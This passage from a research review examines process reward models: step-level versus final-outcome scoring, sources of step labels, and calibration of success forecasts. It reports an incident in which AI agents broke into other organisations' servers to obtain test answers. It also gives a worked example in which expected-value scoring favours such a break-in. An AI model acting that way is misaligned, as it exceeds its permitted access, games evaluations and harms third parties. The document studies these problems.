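and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1 - h(t))$. If three steps carry risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, $S$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.684. The three rewards are about −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, and they add up to $\log 0.684$. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, but their potential, $\log S(t)$, isn't zero at the end, so it doesn't cancel. Training on these rewards alone makes the language model seek solutions that the reward model considers sound.

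$S(t)$ can never rise, so a later step that repairs an error gets no credit. It also doesn't match either standard in the two algebra examples. The right answer is still reachable after the slip and after the expansion, so neither prefix is a wrong state, and a perfect model would score both 1. Zhang, Shan and colleagues also describe $S(t)$ as the likelihood of eventually reaching the correct answer, but that holds only if no later step goes wrong. In the three-step example, $S$ is 0.9 after the first step, while the chance of finishing correctly is 0.684 if the later steps always carry the same risks.

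The assumption isn't enough to locate errors by itself, either. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained one version without labels for the first error in each solution. When it chose among 128 solutions to each competition problem, it chose a correct one 38.2% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the full method.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write the assumption into a definition. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

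$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t$$

because adding text to a flawed prefix leaves the flaw in it. They call this error monotonicity. As a statement about what a prefix contains, it can hardly be false. The risky part comes in training, where a wrong final answer counts as proof that some step was wrong and a right answer as proof that none was. The model estimates an error probability for each prefix, and a weighted average that favours the highest estimates must match the final verdict. (Taking only the highest estimate failed, because the model then learned to judge nothing except the last prefix.)

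Jia and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and their main analysis leaves out self-correction. In one experiment, they took solutions with human step labels and called a solution wrong whenever it contained a wrong step. This guaranteed their assumption that a correct solution contains no wrong steps, and their method came close to matching a model trained on the step labels. When the verdicts came from final answers instead, the method trailed models trained on human step labels. The experiments used different data and models, but the pattern suggests that the final answer is a poor substitute for a verdict on the reasoning.

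Other researchers allow a step to be correct even when it follows an error. Under the annotation rules of *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on a mistake is incorrect, but one that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, doesn't automatically mark later steps as wrong after an early error. If step 2 gives the wrong centrifuge speed, the incubation temperature in step 6 can still be right.

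### What people recorded when they marked steps

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected one of the earliest sets of human step labels, on school-level word problems. Annotators marked the first "major mistake" in each solution, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The instruction combines the two standards, since it covers both the content of the step and whether the correct solution can still be reached from it.

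A language model trained to imitate human solutions and one trained only to get the final answer right had similar final-answer error rates, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of the imitating model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the other model's. These last two figures are imprecise because raters often disagreed. One solution included the claim that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks.

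A reward model from the same study was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn against generalising, because in such problems a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, so the two standards nearly coincide. They expect the standards to diverge more in other domains, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated outcome.

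*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used a far larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps negative.

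The requirement of progress mattered. In an early phase, annotators who found every proposed step bad could write their own and carry on. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but made little progress. Such a solution would pass a standard of pure correctness. In the later phase, which supplied most of the labels, annotators stopped at the first negative step.

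A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical data, in which the large process reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results there too, so at least with these methods and this much data, training a model to judge steps was a better way to find correct answers than training it on final answers.

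### Labels from people, models and rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. The most common is the rollout, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct answers becomes the step's label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) treats a partial solution as correct if any of its rollouts reaches the correct answer. This rule works if rollouts never recover from an error and at least occasionally succeed from a correct partial solution.

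With eight rollouts, the rule labels the arithmetic slip "correct" almost every time, since the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.2^8 \approx 0.999997$$

For the correct expansion the chance is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, so the rule labels it "incorrect" 43% of the time.

Xie and colleagues compared such labels with the human labels in PRM800K. With rollouts from seven different Qwen models, the two sets matched on 61% to 67% of steps, while random guessing would match on half. Bigger models didn't reliably match better. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A more capable model fails less often after a correct step, but it also recovers more often from a wrong one.

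The researchers then had a language model look for rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step being judged, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 67% and 69%, so repairs caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained. Repairs may also be less common than they appear. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on solutions full of self-checking improved accuracy by making the model's first attempt better, not by teaching it to fix its mistakes.

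The most informative comparison comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources and tested it in two ways. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution, as marked by people. In the other test, the model chose the best of eight solutions and was scored only on the final answer.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | First-error detection (F1) | Correct choices from eight |
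|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgements by a 72-billion-parameter language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with the least data, while the Qwen team's rollouts were best for choosing final answers. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of the models. ProcessBench also favours human labels, because people decided where its errors are. Still, we would expect this pattern if the two kinds of label measure different things.

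Difficulty accounts for part of the gap. On easy word problems, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts scored 74.0, while the model trained on human labels scored 68.2. On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained model scored 19.4 and the other 50.7. The rollout-trained model marked only 41.3% of fully correct olympiad solutions as error-free. A language model often fails at olympiad problems even after a flawless start, so good steps get low scores from rollouts. The model trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite problem, accepting 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions but finding the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

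The clearest test uses the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Averaged over the four problem sets, the Math-Shepherd model found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

Step scores from the two kinds of model should also be combined differently. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that a whole solution is correct, which makes sense if each score concerns one step. A forecast of success is already based on everything written so far, so the latest forecast is based on the most information. Multiplying forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.315, although the latest forecast is 0.9. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for models trained on rollouts, while products or minimums worked better for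 models trained on human or model judgements. The table uses products throughout, so it probably understates how well rollout labels work for choosing answers.

For their final models, they kept only the solutions where rollouts and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, about 1.5 million of the initial 3 million. These step-labelled models had the large lead on ProcessBench described in an earlier section, and their step labels didn't come from human annotators. The 7-billion-parameter version still had the best overall result in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). So judging steps by a separate standard doesn't require a person to mark each one, as long as something examines the step itself.

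### When people care how a result came about

Mathematics has an unusually clear standard for judging steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action by an agent isn't clear-cut, and that researchers instead estimate it from eventual outcomes. Even judges with written criteria can disagree. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for systems that search for documents before they answer, compared its step labels with those of a leading AI model using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the criterion was whether the text added new and useful information.

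But people can object to a step for reasons other than incorrectness. The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer use the term procedural utility for the value people place on how something comes about, apart from what they get. Self-employed people tend to report more satisfaction with their work than employees with similar pay and hours, which these economists attribute to independence. Frey and Stutzer also studied Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens more direct votes on policy than others. Foreign residents live with the resulting policies but can't vote. Life satisfaction was higher in cantons with more direct democracy, and the difference was larger for citizens than for foreigners. Citizens' extra satisfaction may come from taking part, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

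If people care how a result is produced, they can value two identical outputs differently. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight may object if it reads their private messages to find a passport number, even though the ticket is the same. Scoring each step separately could capture such objections. MONA, a training method, uses scores of this kind: an overseer approves or disapproves of each action without waiting for the result.

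*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects human judgements of agents' steps. The agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, in tasks with about nine subgoals that depend on one another. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The dataset has 67,264 labels across 305 tasks and took more than 5,000 hours of work.

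Independent annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. The best AI judge nearly matched people on completion but did much worse on the other two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say either that it made progress or that it didn't.

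These labels contain information that the outcome alone does not. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, sometimes completed every subgoal but wandered along the way, once spending 59 steps without progress. The labels don't measure whether a step is correct or predict whether the task will succeed, since a step can advance one subgoal in a task that later fails.

The four labels also don't record whether an action was acceptable, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues motivate their work partly by the danger that strong agents will reach the right result in undesirable ways. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test. An agent that broke into a server to finish a subgoal could earn full marks for progress and completion.

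### Moving the standard into the final preference

Defenders of the expected final preference have a good reply. A final preference doesn't have to concern only the finished output. People can compare whole trajectories, including every step, and mark one down for a false statement or a break-in. Standard reinforcement learning allows this, because rewards can attach to actions as well as to results. The score of a partial state is then the expected value of the whole trajectory:

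$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\, U(\tau) \;\big|\; x, y_{1:t} \big]$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a trajectory loses 0.5 if it contains any wrong step. The arithmetic slip then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.8. Procedural utility therefore refutes only the version of the view in which all the value comes from the finished output.

However, the reply makes the view harder to test. If any objection to a step can be treated as a feature of the trajectory, no judgement about steps could count against the claim that scores express final preferences. The judgements also take longer to make. Comparing two finished spreadsheets may take minutes, whereas the OSWorld-Pro annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task.

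The score has to depend on the history as well as the current situation. Two identical folders have different values if the agent downloaded one lawfully and stole the other, but a scorer given only the current screen can't tell them apart.

A single total also doesn't show why a step got its score. A flawless step with a 30% chance of success and no risk of later errors scores 0.3, the same as the arithmetic slip. A developer who wants to know whether the step itself was wrong would have to ask that separately.

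The total also lets a good result outweigh a bad step. Suppose success is worth 1, and breaking into a server carries a penalty of 0.5 but raises an agent's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9. The expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so by this measure the agent should break in. A larger penalty would prevent this, but developers would have to set it above anything the agent could gain. Some people would refuse the break-in whatever the odds or prize, which conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that a good enough mixture of gambles can always make up for a bad outcome. A separate standard for steps can express that refusal by ruling the action out before anyone estimates what it would achieve.

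## How well scores forecast the outcome of unfinished work

If an intermediate score is a forecast, we can check it against what happens. But first we have to say who will finish the work, because until then the score is neither right nor wrong. The half-written report is worth 0.44 with its first writer, who finishes well 30% of the time. With a second writer, who finishes well 80% of the time, the same pages are worth

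$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$$

A score of 0.6 would be too high for the first writer and too low for the second.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score along these lines. Let $r$ be the score of a prefix. Let $q^{\pi_1}$ be its chance of success if the policy that produced the training labels continues, and $q^{\pi_2}$ its chance if the policy now in use continues. Then

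$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

Suppose a model trained on the second writer's work estimates a 0.75 chance of a good report. That estimate is 0.05 too low for the second writer and 0.45 too high for the first. Further training on the second writer's work would not correct the error for the first.

Qiao and colleagues found both kinds of error in a process reward model for mathematics problems with images. When the labelling policy stayed the same, errors scattered around zero on familiar problems and were much larger on an unfamiliar set. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

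### Brier score and calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the prefixes it scores at 0.7, 70% turn out well. Researchers commonly use two measures. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast $\hat{y}$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. It then averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts $n_b$:

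$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big| \text{mean forecast}_b - \text{success rate}_b \big|$$

As an example, take ten half-written solutions to easy problems, of which five end well, and ten to hard problems, of which two end well. Three scorers rate them:

| Scorer | Score for easy problems | Score for hard problems | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
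| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0 |

The optimistic scorer is 0.3 too high on half the solutions and correct on the rest, so its ECE is 0.15. The uniform scorer gives every solution the overall success rate, 7 in 20, and gets an ECE of zero even though it doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Unlike ECE, the Brier score separates the uniform scorer from the accurate one. But even the accurate scorer's Brier score isn't zero, since nobody can predict which five of the ten easy solutions will succeed.

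Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that ranking doesn't require calibration. The optimistic and accurate scorers both put the easy problems first, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates would behave identically with either, as long as the distortion preserves the order. A scorer that overrates only confident-sounding steps will also misrank them. Calibration matters when a system uses the score itself, for instance to decide when to give up, when to ask a person for help, or how many more attempts to make.

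### How far process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested whether the scores of process reward models are calibrated forecasts of success. Six language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem. From the end of each step in a solution, the researchers had the same language model continue eight times. The share of correct continuations served as the partial solution's true success rate, which they compared with the process reward model's score.

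The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American contest, which have 60 problems between them. The table gives the ECE before and after Park and colleagues' correction. The two R1 models are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Language model that continues | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
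|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Before the correction, the scores were mostly too high. Park and colleagues computed a Brier score that counts only overestimates, and it made up at least 70% of the full Brier score on MATH500 and more than 96% on AIME.

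Some of this optimism may come from treating a score for correctness as a forecast. The process reward model in the table is the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to recognise correct steps. If a weak solver starts a hard problem well and then fails, a score near 1 for its first steps is accurate about those steps but greatly overestimates the solver's chance of success. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Park and colleagues also saw overestimates from a model trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset, whose labels come only from rollouts. Neither process reward model receives information about which language model will continue the solution.

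Their correction retrains a small part of the process reward model on rollouts from the language model in question, using 500 other problems. The retrained model predicts three quantiles of the success rate: the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat{r}$ and a measured success rate $\tilde{p}$, the loss is

$$\beta \max(0,\, \tilde{p} - \hat{r}) + (1 - \beta) \max(0,\, \hat{r} - \tilde{p})$$

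With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is the same for predicting too high as for predicting too low, and the best prediction is the median. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting too high is penalized nine times as much, so the model predicts a low value that the true rate should fall below only one time in ten. The "after" columns in the table use the median.

Part of the large improvement on AIME comes from giving nearly every attempt the same low forecast. Llama 3.2 1B solves an AIME problem on only 0.4% of attempts, so a model that always predicted failure would be almost perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues also report a version of the calibration error that gives every bin equal weight, however few forecasts it contains. On AIME this error fell less, from 0.36–0.49 to 0.13–0.40, because the occasional high forecast was still unreliable.

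Standard corrections did worse on AIME. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts every score with the same curve, which works if all scores are too high in the same way. Retraining can correct scores differently depending on the kind of question and how far along the solution is.

### The cost of optimism

Park and colleagues use the forecasts to decide how many attempts to make at a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have at least one correct answer with probability $C$, we need

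$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

A system needs 5 attempts to have at least a 95% chance of producing a correct answer if its success rate is 0.5, but 29 if the rate is 0.1. If an optimistic scorer reports 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the system stops after 5 attempts, and its chance of having a correct answer is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ instead of the intended 0.95. These attempt counts are lower limits in practice, because something must also recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

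In the experiments, the target was 99% and the limit was 64 attempts. On MATH500, the uncorrected scores put the chance of success near 100% before any work began, so every language model made about one attempt per problem. Llama 3.2 1B got 22.8% of the problems right this way, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With the corrected 10th-percentile forecast, it averaged 41 attempts and got 46.2% right. The stronger R1 Qwen 7B averaged 20 attempts and got 85.7% right, compared with 86.4% when it made 64.

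On AIME, the corrected forecasts saved almost nothing because they called for at least 91% of the maximum for every language model. That is appropriate for problems the models rarely solve. Compared with a fixed 64 attempts, accuracy was higher for three models and lower for the other three, but these differences mean little because one AIME problem is worth 1.7 percentage points.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the estimate

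A forecast of 0.5 can mean two things. The scorer may know that this prefix succeeds half the time, or it may have no idea whether the success rate is 0.1 or 0.9. For a single attempt the difference doesn't matter, because the chance of success is 0.5 in both cases. But suppose the system makes five attempts. If the rate is known to be 0.5, at least one succeeds with probability 0.97. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the probability is

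$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1^5) \approx 0.70$$

and reaching 95% takes 22 attempts. More attempts help with bad luck, but they do little for a prefix that was hopeless from the start.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) predict the whole distribution of possible success rates and average over it to choose the number of attempts, as in the calculation above. Quantile regression fixes its quantiles before training and fits each one separately, so the predicted 60th percentile can fall below the 50th. Their method prevents this by using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another. It takes both the process reward model's score and its internal activations as input.

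The method reduced the ECE by 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, averaged over the same six language models. Quantile regression reduced it by 47% and 25%. But the quantile regression in this comparison was a single layer added to fixed activations. Park and colleagues had also adjusted weights inside the network, and they reported much lower errors on AIME. In addition, the MATH500 figures include problems used in training. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that optimal transport is better than the original correction.

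Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix a process reward model that ranks prefixes badly. With a different scorer, ReasonEval, the correction worsened the Brier score for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, build the second kind of uncertainty into training. Their data record how many of 16 continuations from each prefix succeeded. Standard training treats 8 successes out of 16 as a target of exactly 0.5, although a prefix with a true rate of 0.5 would give 6 or fewer successes more than a fifth of the time. Their model, BetaPRM, instead predicts a Beta distribution over the success rate. This distribution has a mean $\mu$, which is the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which expresses how far to trust it. Its standard deviation is

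$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1 - \mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, a concentration of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.29 and makes every count from 0 to 16 equally likely. A concentration of 98 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and makes counts near 8 the most likely. Training rewards the model for giving the observed count a high probability, so a confident forecast does better than a less confident one if it is right and worse if it is wrong.

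BetaPRM was better than a standard process reward model at choosing among 16 solutions, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four underlying models. It was about equally good at finding wrong steps. Li and colleagues then used its uncertainty to stop early when one solution was clearly ahead, and otherwise to write new continuations from doubtful prefixes. This method generated 17% to 34% less text than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly.

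A further experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues ran the same procedure with a standard process reward model and used $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as its uncertainty, which reflects only how unpredictable the outcome is. On MathVision, a set of problems with images, this version with one of the underlying models got 22.4% right and generated 27% more text than the BetaPRM version, which got 26.0% right. The learned concentration therefore seems to carry information that the score alone doesn't. But part of the gain may come from BetaPRM's better scores, since the comparison changed both the scores and the uncertainty measure.

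Neither uncertainty covers a change of writer. BetaPRM can assign high confidence to a success rate that applies only to the policy that produced its labels. Qiao and colleagues try to allow for this with an ensemble of scorers. They give more weight to the scorers that best explain held-out rollouts, then shift weight towards those that give lower scores. If three equally reliable scorers give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.63, and a moderate shift lowers it to about 0.5. This helps if the new writer is weaker than the old one, which Qiao and colleagues consider the usual case. But the shift doesn't depend on who the new writer is, so it would make an accurate score too low for a stronger writer.

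### Forecasts for agents

An agent can often undo a mistake easily, for example by pressing the back button after opening the wrong page in a web shop. An agent that must log in before posting a comment has to leave the page where the comment will go. Xi and colleagues therefore train AgentPRM to predict both the chance of eventual success after an action, which they call promise, and the change in that chance from the previous action, which they call progress.

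AgentPRM also replaces the optimistic labelling rule from the previous section, which marks a step as correct if even one rollout from it succeeds. It instead learns from complete runs by temporal-difference learning and needs no extra rollouts from each step.

A 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 76.0% of simulated web shopping tasks when AgentPRM guided a search that kept eight candidates and tried eight actions from each. It succeeded in 54.5% with a scorer that predicted only promise and 57.0% with one trained on final outcomes. In a crafting game, the success rates were 56.7%, 44.3% and 43.3%, in the same order. AgentPRM was also over eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers at choosing the best of several complete attempts. These tests all measure ranking. A scorer that doubled every probability below 0.5 and raised the rest to 1 might do nearly as well, so we can't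 tell from these results whether a promise of 0.6 means six successes in ten.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) depends more directly on the probabilities. It makes benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its result is clear. In one software task, for example, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it. EarlyEval trains two small classifiers on other agents' runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their inputs include counts of edits, errors and tests, the text of the run, and sometimes its overlap with a reference solution. EarlyEval converts their outputs to probabilities with a logistic curve fitted on held-out runs, and stops a run when either probability passes a threshold.

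On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a threshold of 0.95 stopped 35% of runs early and reduced the total number of steps by 26%. The predicted result was right in 95% of the stopped runs. Each agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average.

The results at different thresholds also test calibration. If the probabilities were correct, at least 85% of the runs stopped at a threshold of 0.85 would end as predicted. An agent here is a language model and its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and manages its prompts. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues excluded either all runs with the tested agent's language model or all runs with its scaffold from the training data.

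| Threshold | Success forecasts, SWE-bench Verified | Success forecasts, TerminalBench, new model | Success forecasts, TerminalBench, new scaffold | Failure forecasts, TerminalBench, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 61.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.85 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.95 | 93.9% | 83.8% | 65.6% | 92.7% |

Forecasts of success were about as accurate as their stated confidence implied on SWE-bench Verified, where every agent used the same scaffold, but they were far too confident with a new scaffold. (The last row for TerminalBench success forecasts covers at most a few dozen runs, but the first two rows cover hundreds.) The scaffold is part of the continuation policy, and changing it reduced the forecasts' accuracy more than changing the language model did. Forecasts of failure remained much more accurate, perhaps because an agent that keeps retrying the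 same edit against the same error looks similar in any scaffold.

Simply asking a model for a forecast works less well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 hard software tasks to agents built on three leading models of late 2025. At 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, they asked the same model to estimate the chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.37 to 0.17, while the agent succeeded 27% of the time. But the estimates fell less on average for failed runs (0.38) than for successful ones (0.46). Given one run of each kind, the halfway estimate was higher for the successful run only 52% of the time.

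This steady decline is also evidence against reading the estimates as expected outcomes. A correct forecast should not drift in a predictable direction, but Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, so lowering the early estimates could have made them more accurate. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports the same pattern in eight models acting in physical or simulated environments. The models generally expected near-complete success before they started, then lowered their forecasts as they worked. Even after finishing, their judgements of whether they had succeeded had calibration errors of 9% to 35%.

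### Forecasts of human preferences

All of these tests check scores against a definite outcome, such as an answer key or a benchmark's success test. For a half-written essay, the outcome would be the verdict of people who read the finished essay. No published study seems to calibrate the scores of prefixes against such verdicts.

Nikulkov's check of temporally coherent reward models comes close, but it compares each intermediate score with the same model's final score. Agreement between them shows that the model is consistent with itself. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers and can tell from the first paragraph that an answer will be long. Its early score could predict its final score perfectly, and both would be wrong about what people prefer. The error of a prefix score as a forecast of human judgement again has two parts:

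$$r(\text{prefix}) - \mathbb{E}[\text{human}] = \big(r(\text{prefix}) - \mathbb{E}[r(\text{finished})]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{finished}) - \text{human}\big]$$

where the averages run over the ways of finishing that prefix, and "human" is people's verdict on the same scale as the score. Nikulkov measured the first part.

Researchers have studied whether reward models are calibrated on finished answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines a reward model as calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 70% chance of being preferred in a comparison are preferred 70% of the time. But a model can be calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for answers that begin with a particular prefix. If it scores answers that open confidently too high and answers that open cautiously too low, the errors can cancel over the whole dataset even though the score of every confident opening is too high.

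Other work stops short of this test in different ways:

- *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to match the distribution of preferences between two answers, but the answers are finished, and most of the preference labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- *SCRIBE* (2026) does score parts of a task. It adjusts a judge's scores for an agent's subgoals to match how often the task then succeeds. People checked 100 of these scores, but only for whether they reasonably reflected the quality of the subgoal.
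- Xie and colleagues, who proposed the score consistency requirement, train on prefixes and use another reward model as a stand-in for human preference.

To test the forecasts directly, researchers could have the same writer finish each prefix several times and the same group of readers compare each result with a standard alternative. They would then check each prefix's score against the share of comparisons its endings won. With 500 prefixes, eight endings each and five readers per ending, the study would need 20,000 judgements, fewer than Whitfill and Slocum collected when they asked annotators to put a price on the difference between answers.

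Researchers could run a version of this test that takes less work by using existing datasets of human comparisons. They could cut both answers in each pair in half, convert the difference between the prefixes' scores into a probability with the logistic function, and count how often people preferred the finished answer whose prefix scored higher. Each prefix would have only one ending, but thousands of pairs are enough to measure calibration for the writers in the dataset.

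This test could also show whether a prefix score is a forecast of the finished answer's expected score or a prediction of which finished answer people will prefer, a distinction that can't be drawn from accuracy. In the earlier example, prefix A always leads to an answer worth 0, while B usually leads to one worth 2 and occasionally to one worth −20. A model that forecasts the expected score puts B 0.2 below A, which the logistic function converts to a 45% chance that B's answer wins, but the true chance is 79%. A perfect forecaster of expected scores would therefore fail the calibration test, while a model trained to predict people's preferences between finished answers could pass it.

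## Whether judgements made before the outcome agree with judgements made after it

People often judge work before they can know how it will turn out. A reader may approve a half-written report because its outline looks sensible, then change their mind when the finished version proves useless. The approval is a foresight judgement, and the later verdict is a hindsight judgement.

Much ordinary preference data consists of foresight judgements, even when people compare complete answers. If the answer is a plan or a piece of advice, the annotator has to guess what would happen if someone followed it.

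### Plans people choose and plans that help them

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested such guesses with Planorama, an interface in which 126 people used plans to answer 300 questions. Half were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required several facts. GPT-4o had got all of them wrong without a plan. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, usually of two or three steps, that didn't reveal the answer.

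Most participants first looked at both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The interface then showed them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, one step at a time. They had 180 seconds and could use a calculator for mathematics and a web search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

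Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because skilled people happened to receive it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. The chance that person $j$ answers correctly with question and plan $i$ is

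$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply success depends on skill. With $\gamma_i = 1$, a person of skill 1 succeeds 73% of the time at difficulty 0 and 50% of the time at difficulty 1. A linked equation uses the same difficulty to predict how long correct answers take. Each question has two plans, and the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

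The table shows how often each judge picked that plan, counting a tie as half. The GPT-4o agent in the last row carried out the plans itself, and its "pick" is the plan it did better with.

| Judge | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help a person more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
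| GPT-4o agent's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions in each column, chance alone could produce figures up to about 58%, so most of these are compatible with guessing. For 129 of the 300 questions, most participants preferred the less helpful plan.

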